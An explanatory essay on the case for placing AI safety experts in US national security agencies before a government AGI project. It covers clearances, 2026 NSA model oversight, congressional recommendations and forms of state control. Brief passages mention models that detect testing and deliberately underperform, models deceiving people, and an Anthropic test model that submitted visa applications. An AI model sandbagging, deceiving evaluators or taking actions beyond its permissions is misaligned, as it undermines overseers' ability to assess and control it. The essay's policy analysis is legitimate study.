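# Placing AI safety experts in national security agencies before a government AGI project

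## What is the argument for placing AI safety experts in national security agencies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models and are trying to build AGI. They are known as frontier labs. Nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Some people who work on alignment expect the United States government to eventually run the effort to build AGI or direct the companies building it. They conclude that AI safety specialists should take jobs in the defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies beforehand, so that someone who understands alignment is present when the project starts.

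The idea has mostly circulated in fragments. In May 2024 Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, urged people at frontier labs to "seriously consider quitting" for government and policy work, partly to help national security officials understand AI risk. A month later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, starts from the assumption that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern AI well. Put together, the fragments make a chain of six premises:

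1. A state will run AGI development, or direct the companies that do it.
2. The decisions that matter most for the project's safety will come early and in secret.
3. Only people who already hold security clearances and suitable posts can shape those decisions.
4. The government cannot recruit and clear such people fast enough once the project has begun.
5. The people who go in will have influence, and will keep the aims they came with.
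6. Preparing in this way does not itself make things worse, for instance by bringing the project on sooner.

Timing matters in other areas of policy too. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes "policy windows" that open suddenly after a crisis or a discovery. Its example is COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. People who switch fields only after a window opens may be too late. This supports acquiring expertise early more than it supports taking a government job early, because the guide does not claim that those specialists were already officials, and it advises against aiming for one narrow post, since nobody knows which offices will matter in five years.

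### Clearances, compartments and secret decisions

Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and a person needs a clearance to see it. Orange's *Landing a Cleared Job Without an Active Clearance* lists three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Much intelligence is also restricted as sensitive compartmented information, which Orange describes as a decision about access more than a clearance. A compartment is a restricted program whose managers admit cleared people one by one. An alignment specialist with a Top Secret clearance could therefore work in the same building as an AGI project and never hear of it. To get a clearance at all, a person needs a sponsor, which is an agency or contractor that requests it for a particular job.

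The government already makes some decisions about frontier AI behind these barriers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies may choose whether to give the government early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, which rests on classified benchmarks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it normally can on a federal standard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized its framework for testing models in August and had still not published it in September.

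The most striking evidence came in December, when VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It also asked the labs to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption. Those conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

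This is good evidence that important decisions about AI can be made early and in private, but weaker evidence that only cleared officials can shape them. The labs brought the encryption problem to the government, so some of their employees knew about it before anyone at the NSA did. The evidence also all concerns the testing of company models, so it doesn't show how officials would design a project of their own.

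### The agencies that matter

The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, includes the NSA. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the best models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The NSA wants to do more of this work. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

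The Director of National Intelligence oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. In October Trump chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Department of Energy is also relevant because it builds and maintains nuclear weapons and oversees the national laboratories, which house some of the country's largest supercomputers.

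These four agencies already have a role in securing advanced AI. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 instructs the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments and of the NSA, along with the Director of National Intelligence, to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum also requires any AI system the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to a description of alignment. But the Service also sees an apparent shift in federal policy from this kind of AI safety toward AI security, meaning the protection of AI from thieves and hackers. The NSA's definition of a covered frontier model is also based on what a model can do in cyber operations. An alignment researcher who joined in 2026 would be joining agencies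 whose orders are mostly about security.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, has a small staff and evaluates frontier models. The labs took their encryption findings to CAISI as well as to the NSA.

### What an alignment expert could do inside a project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It covers only how to make such a project less dangerous and takes no position on whether one is likely or desirable.

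Much of the work would be setting test requirements. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. Somebody has to write that list and choose the tests. Reporting thresholds should be well below the thresholds for stopping, so that leaders get some warning.

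An expert could also review designs. Under the proposal, a team would need permission to begin training a model, to continue to later stages of training, to use the model inside the project, and to give it access to more systems or data. Each time, the team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of a board would have to approve it. Reading a safety case takes specialist knowledge because a good test result can mislead. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model might deliberately underperform to hide what it can do.

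Safety experts could also advise on when to stop training. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary because it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them. Under this proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, with longer pauses requiring more senior approval.

The experts' least technical task, telling leaders what is not known, may be the hardest. The proposal includes a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, with the caveat that no established method for this exists. Officials who have worked with nuclear reactors are used to well-founded risk figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An estimate of the risk from an AI system might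 look just as reliable in a briefing, and a safety expert could explain that it is closer to a considered guess.

Several of these features are much easier to set up at the start. The board's binding authority would need an act of Congress, and stopping rules are easier to agree on before anyone wants to break them. That is a fair argument for involving experts early, but it does not follow that they must already be officials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from CAISI and from independent research organizations outside government, such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI.

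*Implications of the AI security gap* points out that most safety research consists of probing the most capable model available to see how it responds. Strict security limits who may do that, which would make the research harder for outsiders. The essay also warns that researchers on the inside would wait for approval before running many of their experiments.

### How the case weakens when a premise fails

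Most steps in the argument are questions of fact or forecasting that evidence can settle, at least in principle. They include whether a government project will come, how secretly it will make decisions, whom its leaders will listen to, and how fast they can hire. Whether people keep their aims after years in an agency is also a factual question, though the answer matters only to someone who thinks those aims are good. Whether preparing makes things worse is partly a value judgment, because it depends on how bad a government project would be compared with companies racing each other.

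A person can find each of the argument's six premises plausible and still have good reason to doubt the argument as a whole. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. These figures are too crude to use as estimates, because the premises are not independent (a government that runs an AGI project will probably run it in secret) and most of them can be partly true.

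Without a government project, the placements would lose most of their special purpose, though the agencies would still test and buy AI and could use people who understand it. Their value is less clear in intermediate cases, such as what some writers call soft nationalization, in which the government controls the labs through rules, contracts and pressure without owning them. The government has already done some of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Under soft nationalization, the people who design and train the systems remain company employees, so a safety job at a lab might be worth more than one at the Pentagon.

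If the key decisions are made late or in public, experts can publish, testify and lobby as they do in other fields. If the project absorbs the labs, it may absorb their safety teams too; Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it might draft most of the labs' employees. Specialists who had joined an agency years earlier would then not be the only people there who understood alignment, and their advantage would be knowing how the agency works and whom to call.

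The difficulty of late recruitment depends on how lead time compares with warning time. Lead time runs from applying for a post to having the access and standing to be useful in it. Warning time runs from the first clear signs of a project to the decisions that fix its design. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Experts recruited after the first signs of a project would therefore arrive too late to shape its design if officials settled it in a few weeks, but could still arrive in time if officials took two years.

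An expert who gains no influence has wasted some years, but one who gains influence and no longer holds the aims they started with may do harm, by giving the project skilled help and an undeserved reputation for safety. *AI policy in the US government*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, lists a version of this danger in government work: sending the message that the risks are under control when they are not.

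The last premise differs from the others because, if it is false, the placements could do harm instead of good. Suppose that they make a government project a tenth less dangerous, but also a tenth more likely. If the world would be safe without the project, the two effects almost cancel out. If the alternative is an uncontrolled race between companies, making the project more likely does less harm and might even help. People who agree on every fact about the agencies can therefore still disagree about the proposal, because they expect different things to happen without the project.

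### Three versions of the proposal

The strongest version of the proposal is to take a permanent post now, which makes sense only if all six premises hold to a fair degree. 80,000 Hours agrees that being inside government lets people act when an opportunity arises, but it generally does not recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It has recommended few roles in the Defense Department, where it sees significant potential for harm, and it warns that most colleagues in government will not make AI safety their priority.

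A more cautious version is for experts to stay outside government but make themselves easy to clear and hire. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national reserve corps of experts vetted in advance by the government. They would serve for short stints, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists, and train together between emergencies. The Institute argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector salaries would cost too much, and that people still working at the frontier have the most current knowledge. If the scheme worked, recruiting experts late would be less of a problem, which would remove much of the reason for them to join early. However, the Institute designed the corps for crises such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. Reservists might arrive promptly for an accident but have missed the meetings months earlier where the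 project's stopping rules were set.

Safety experts can also advise agencies from outside. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that classified state programs are notoriously hard to oversee, so frameworks for overseeing a government AGI project must exist before it begins. People without a security clearance can work on those frameworks. Others can build relationships with officials. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, advertised for a national security specialist to do this, at a salary of $150,000 to $240,000. Its notice, *US/National Security Specialist*, asked for a prior security clearance and at least three years' experience in American defense or intelligence, so the organization wanted someone with inside experience even for an outside job.

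## Who has predicted or recommended a government AGI project?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who work on AI and national security at Gladstone AI, write that people in Silicon Valley talked about a Manhattan Project for advanced AI for years before the idea reached Washington (Harris and Harris 2025). The Harrises credit Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a government AGI project its first recommendation. The Harrises' report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, followed in spring 2025 and describes what such a project would need.

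Aschenbrenner made a forecast, and the commission wanted Congress to act. The Harris brothers mostly wrote about what would go wrong if the country started a project unprepared. They and Aschenbrenner look beyond AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, which Aschenbrenner expects shortly after AGI.

### Why the government would step in

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the way a government AGI project would start to the US response to COVID-19. He recalls that in February 2020 cases were growing exponentially, but almost nobody in authority took them seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expected a few more years of startling AI models and then a scare, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated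 the labs. He predicted that officials would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project by 2026 or 2027, and would have one by 2027 or 2028.

He thinks security concerns alone would force the government to get involved, because a private company probably can't stop an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence to steal a complete copy of its model. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he compares leaving its development to private companies to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

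Aschenbrenner's argument about safety bears most directly on alignment specialists. He imagines that the project's alignment measurements are ambiguous. Delaying the next training run by three months would give the researchers more confidence, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. He trusts a government chain of command to take the decision about whether to delay more seriously than a startup would, though he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. Whoever decides will need an alignment specialist to explain how worrying the ambiguous measurements are, because an intelligence officer can't.

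The pandemic shows that Congress can spend a lot of money quickly. It is weaker evidence that the government would take over AGI development, because the government paid private companies to make the vaccines. Aschenbrenner's other precedent, the atomic bomb project, developed much more slowly. According to Aschenbrenner, Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Someone who foresaw the project in 1939 would have had about two years to find a useful job.

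Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is easier to dispute than his prediction that the government would step in as AGI approached. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But someone who expected AGI in 2035 could still believe that the government would step in. By 2026, roughly when Aschenbrenner said they would, the national security agencies had become involved, although they were testing companies' models rather than managing a merged lab.

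Harris and Harris also start from security, but they investigated it by interviewing more than 100 specialists over twelve months. These included lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, special forces operators, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with a team of former special operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought it would then take at least six months to get a facility worth about $2 billion back online.

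They also concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. On this view, the United States has no real lead to protect until it secures the labs.

Readers can check very little of this, because Harris and Harris quote most of their sources anonymously and black out whole passages. The claim about penetration relies largely on the judgment of former officials whose job was to look for spies, though some public cases support it, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. The data center finding is better supported, because the man responsible for the building estimated the damage himself.

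Harris and Harris expect that if there is a government AGI project, officials will recognize the need for it suddenly and wish they had had more time to prepare. They are thinking mainly of buildings, chips and transformers, which take years to supply. The same argument applies to placing safety experts early.

### What the commission recommended, and on what evidence

The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. For the program, the commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with corresponding funding, for deals with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs. DX is the higher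 of two priority ratings for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so the project would get chips and electrical equipment sooner.

Neither step concerns safety. The commission didn't propose test requirements or stopping rules, and it didn't say who would work on the project or be responsible for alignment. If Congress had followed the recommendation as written, the project would have had money and priority before it had anyone to tell its leaders when to slow down. This lends some support to the worry behind the placement argument.

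Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were definitely risks along the way that people would have to confront, but most of his answer was about who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it.

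The commission published little evidence that China is racing to AGI. Its recommendation is in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), whose key findings don't mention AGI. According to those findings, China is investing heavily in AI for economic growth and military use, with mixed success, while the United States leads in models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, in advanced chips. The chapter cites a 2017 Chinese plan to become a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, but a government could adopt that goal without believing that AGI was possible. The chapter also mentions Project 596, the national crash program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. Its success is a reason to think that China could run a similar program for AGI, but it isn't evidence that China has started one.

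The chapter also refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The commission's definition of AGI combines two different thresholds, describing systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI system could meet the first and fail the second, so it isn't clear what the program would have to build to succeed. These mistakes suggest that the commission would have benefited from having an AI specialist read the draft, though they aren't evidence about China's intentions.

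The commission may have known more than it published, since it receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. But Kuiken's account suggests that his own case didn't depend on secret intelligence. He told Axios that he had urged the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them if China was further ahead than they thought. This argument from precaution has some force, since intelligence agencies do miss things. But it would hold whatever China was doing, so no finding about Chinese AI could count against it.

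Harris and Harris are more definite and write that the race to superintelligence is already on. They point to a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan (about $137 billion) in AI infrastructure. They prefer a figure of $275 billion, which adjusts for lower prices in China. They also cite reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. Both the plan and the passport measure would also make sense if China simply regarded AI as a valuable industry with secrets worth guarding.

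*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a later paper by one of the commission's analysts, makes the race look less likely. Luong explains that the Chinese term often translated as AGI means broadly capable AI and implies no comparison to human intelligence. Chinese policy on it focuses on goals such as raising manufacturing productivity. Four American companies put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by one estimate, though another put Chinese spending at $98 billion. xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much training computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used the most of any Chinese model.

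Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If the shortage explains it, China could change course once it had the chips. Chinese labs have also come close to the American frontier with far less computing power, so they can compete despite low spending. The USCC gave AI less prominence the following year. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has chapters on space, supply chains and electric power, but none on AI.

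There is little evidence that China is racing to build AGI, which makes an American crash program less wise but not much less likely, since Congress can fund one out of fear. Because the evidence is thin, safety experts could also do useful work outside the project. Harris and Harris want the intelligence agencies to collect much more on Chinese research into both AI capabilities and alignment. They argue that one benefit would be the option of not building superintelligence if it looked too hard to control. An analyst who could tell a real Chinese breakthrough from an ordinary product launch might do more for safety than someone reviewing test results at the American project.

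### A project run through contracts

Aschenbrenner, Kuiken and the Harris brothers all expect the labs' own employees to do much of the technical work. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the project need not involve literal nationalization, and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He suggests a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies, after the labs have "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agreed to merge. Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had worked the same way.

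Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project well from day to day. They thought that AI moves too fast and that the government can't deploy money or technical talent quickly enough. The doubters included people who worked in government. The Harris brothers concluded that if one department had to oversee the project, it would probably be the Department of Energy. They would limit its role to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command.

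Funding is another reason they favor this division of labor. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They therefore propose that private investors keep paying for more capable models, in return for a share of the profits from any that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight, because investors have little reason to.

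Under that arrangement, the government's own staff would monitor for loss of control, and they would need to understand what they were seeing. Many lab researchers told Harris and Harris that they wanted to share their concerns with officials but that their employers didn't allow it, and officials complained that company policy teams chose what they got to see. An alignment specialist in government would know what to ask for. So would an official who could talk directly to the labs' researchers, and Harris and Harris propose giving officials that access.

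Everyone the brothers consulted on the point agreed that a superintelligence data center would use too much electricity to hide from foreign governments. The brothers expect rivals to respond with sabotage, a danger they discussed with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The project's internal decisions might stay secret, but its existence probably wouldn't. Construction would give outsiders who are planning their careers some warning, unless the government took over data centers that were already running.

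### Who would do the work

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers working in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. The government would vet them intensively and monitor them constantly, and they would have less freedom to leave. He writes of "those of us who get the call", so he seems to expect the project to summon people from the AI world when it needs them.

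He comes closest to the placement argument when he writes that, if a project is inevitable, an earlier start would be better, partly because it would leave a couple of years to get key officials "up to speed and prepared". This supports having officials who understand AI, but good briefings might achieve that without placing any alignment researchers in agencies.

Security vetting would make it harder to bring in people from the labs. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and that "a pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers consider it normal for people working on weapons of mass destruction to face detailed questions about their travel and where their relatives live. Vetting would continue after hiring, and staff might have to hand over their phones and laptops for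 review. The brothers accept that the project would lose some of its most capable people as a result and that the rest would work more slowly. They still think many of the best would come, even to a remote site under surveillance, because these researchers regard superintelligence as a calling.

They propose vetting people faster. National security professionals told them that the ordinary process for a Top Secret clearance is too slow and overlooks even some publicly available information. They would use private background checks instead, and suggest that an executive order could make access to the project depend on the results. They would also expand Limited Access Authorization, a program that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners. For data center staff, they say outright that a good private check could replace a government clearance.

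If the government adopted anything like the brothers' plan, a clearance that an alignment researcher had obtained years earlier would lose much of its value. But the government might not adopt it. An agency guarding the most important secret it has ever held could well insist on the slow clearance process it trusts, and the plan would need an executive order that nobody in government is obliged to write.

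Harris and Harris also want the project to have a kind of ombudsman for AI control, an idea suggested to them by a former senior intelligence executive. At least one person would do this job full time, with deep technical expertise and some authority over development and deployment across the whole project, and would report directly to the project's leaders. Warning signs may be ambiguous, and leaders in a race will be tempted to accept a quick fix that hides the problem. Many of the lab insiders they interviewed doubted that their own managers would act on evidence that a model was deceiving people.

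Major decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a dangerous training run, would also need approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different side of the project, including control. Alignment researchers would have legal protection if they told the project's leaders something that their lab's executives disputed. They would also have their own substantial budget for staff and computing power. These safeguards would matter because experts disagree widely about the risk. The alignment researchers whom the brothers consulted typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence between 10% and 80%.

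The ombudsman would be working on a project with offensive as well as protective aims. Harris and Harris say that one of its key aims must be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" (the details are redacted), and that it must be integrated with offensive operations from the beginning. The ombudsman might have to judge whether to loosen a model's restrictions so that it could support a cyberattack. Some alignment researchers would refuse to do that, and others would think it a good reason for an alignment researcher to have the job.

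Harris and Harris don't say where the ombudsman would come from. A researcher straight from a lab wouldn't know the agencies, and a career intelligence officer wouldn't know the models. Placing AI safety experts in the agencies before a project starts would be a way to produce someone who knows both.

### Who tells safety specialists to join first?

A different set of writers has advised people to go into government early. Akash gave this advice most explicitly, in a call for people to leave the frontier labs. But the advice was broad enough that someone who followed it could have ended up in a congressional office or a think tank with no access to classified material. Akash also did not tie it to a project starting by a certain date.

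80,000 Hours' reasons for working in government apply to many kinds of AI policy, whether or not the government ever builds AGI. Apollo Research's job notice suggests an easier way to get the same mix of knowledge, which is to teach AI safety to someone who already has a security clearance.

None of these writers sets out the full argument that an alignment researcher should apply to the NSA now, before a project exists, though most imply it. Aschenbrenner, the commission and the Harris brothers were trying to persuade politicians and people at the labs, so they had no reason to give career advice. A careers organization has to give advice that will still look sensible if the forecast of a government project is wrong.

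The people who predicted a government AGI project lend little authority to the argument for placing safety experts in agencies beforehand. Aschenbrenner considered a project inevitable, but thought the most important open question might be whether it would be competent, including how to organize it and what checks and balances it would need. He complained in 2024 that almost no one was working on this. A good answer would help whoever ended up in charge, and much of the work requires no security clearance.

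## How likely is a government project, and what form would it take?

Aschenbrenner, Kuiken and the Harris brothers all describe a project that leaves much of the work to private companies. How likely a government project is therefore depends on how much state control the definition requires. A government can gain power over a company's work in several ways, most of which don't change who owns the company.

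| Form of control | What officials gain | Where the people responsible for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | A public promise that they can't enforce | Companies |
| Testing access | A look at models before release, and a chance to object | Companies and testing agencies |
| Secrecy rules | A say in who may do or read certain research | Companies, with clearances |
| Contracts and priority orders | Systems adapted for the state, and first claim on supplies | Companies and the agencies that buy from them |
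| Merged public-private project | Command over the aims and pace of training | A joint organization |
| Full ownership | The models, the staff and the profits | Government |

Officials can use the forms on this list in any order, and in 2026 they used several at once. Only a merged project or full ownership would clearly let the government decide what to train and when. The weaker forms can add up to soft nationalization without giving the government that control. Contracts are a borderline case, because an ordinary contract buys a product, but one that paid for most of a lab's training would give officials much the same power as a merger.

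### Why full ownership is unlikely

The 2024 paper that introduced the term "soft nationalization" offered it as a correction to Aschenbrenner. It argued that the Manhattan Project was a poor guide because the government of the 1940s didn't have to take nuclear research away from a large private industry. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. Some of the biggest labs also belonged to companies whose other products relied on their models. Those companies would fight a takeover in the courts and in Congress, and many politicians would side with them because they believed competition had put the United States ahead.

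The price has risen since then. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Buying both companies at those prices would cost about twice the federal government's annual discretionary budget. A president also can't simply seize them. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so without Congress.

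Officials also have tools short of ownership, all with American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Arms makers need a license to export weapons. In 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two failing mortgage companies, and replaced their chief executives. An official who can post an inspector in a lab, block a release and restrict whom the lab sells to has most of the control that ownership would provide, without having to run the company.

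This is a strong argument against full ownership but a weaker one against a merger. Under the Harris brothers' plan, investors would keep paying for the more capable models, so the purchase price would matter much less. The argument also depends on officials choosing the cheapest tool that works, which people in a crisis don't always do. And soft nationalization is hard to refute as a forecast because it covers almost anything Washington might do, from a one-off contract to government seats on a lab's board.

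The same forecast predicted that the government would avoid slowing American AI research unless China agreed to slow down too, with possible exceptions for work that carried large risks and little advantage. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked the labs to pause research that might help break encryption. Such research has obvious advantages for a code-breaking agency, so officials seem to have been more willing to hold back American labs than the forecast predicted.

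### Promises and tests

The White House's formal policy in 2026 avoided government control of AI companies. An early draft of the June executive order asked companies for 90 days of access to their most capable models before release. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing ceremony, and the final version asks for 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the change "a game changer" because the labs could now comply without delaying any releases.

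The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An agency therefore can't cite that section as legal authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress could still create one, or a president could sign a different order.

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, whether or not their developers take part in the program. The label imposes no legal duty, but a company that refused to cooperate after its model was labeled would have to explain why to its customers, including any government agencies.

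Civilian testing had already moved toward secrecy. In May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with developers that allow testing in classified settings. Companies often give CAISI models with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards might hide, according to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). By late June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and the reports prompted a letter to the White House from Senator Budd's office (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

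In August the White House presented its testing framework to the big developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy about not being informed. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the day developers learned this, the National Cyber Director told a conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-weight models (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). A government preparing to take charge of AGI would probably worry more about models it can't recall after release.

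The NSA wants access to "all" models, but DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean several things. The agency might use a model through the company's own service, install a version on government computers, or use one to test the security of classified networks. None of these would give it a say in how the company trains the next model. The deputy director didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system.

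VandeHei compared the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, companies face tighter control than the order provides for. But he doesn't say which models the administration turned down or what legal power it used. It may not have used any, since a lab that wants government contracts and hopes to avoid stricter laws has good reason to comply with a request that isn't legally binding.

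The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest form of control in the table. Trump signed it on September 29 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", which he prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee these measures.

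The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If the companies keep their promises, they and their outside auditors will need more alignment specialists, but the Pentagon will not.

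The Super Intelligence Force might eventually produce something stronger. It adopted its charter on October 15, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. That gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, including a part on "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who serves as a vice chair, will build a system for labs to report break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

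The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced that choice. The choice strengthens the case for placing experts early, because it brings national AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. However, the task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Trump wants it to consult consumers and religious organizations, neither of which would be much use to a team designing a secret crash program.

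### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contracts gave the government less control in 2026 than officials wanted. Early in the year, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic make its Claude models available for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the talks broke down after the company insisted on ruling out some uses, such as mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was ongoing in August.

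Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, obtained exceptions and kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. DiMolfetta writes that the agency was testing the model on the defenses of American military networks and in searches for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the NSA later temporarily lost access to a newer version because of a separate export-control dispute, which the administration has since resolved.

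The Pentagon's main way to pressure Anthropic was to stop buying from it, which was awkward when one of the Pentagon's own agencies wanted the product. The administration chose to buy from several companies so that no single one can hold out, though officials could also have concluded that the government should own what it depends on. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The administration's June memorandum on AI in national security calls for the most advanced models from multiple vendors, and *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary of the memorandum, says the previous policy created "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Merging the labs would recreate the dependence on one supplier that officials say they want to end.

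The administration's plans still rely on AI companies to supply the most advanced models, but some spending points toward a larger state role. The memorandum calls for high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems at scale, though these wouldn't necessarily be used to train models. The Energy Department also has its Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to science.

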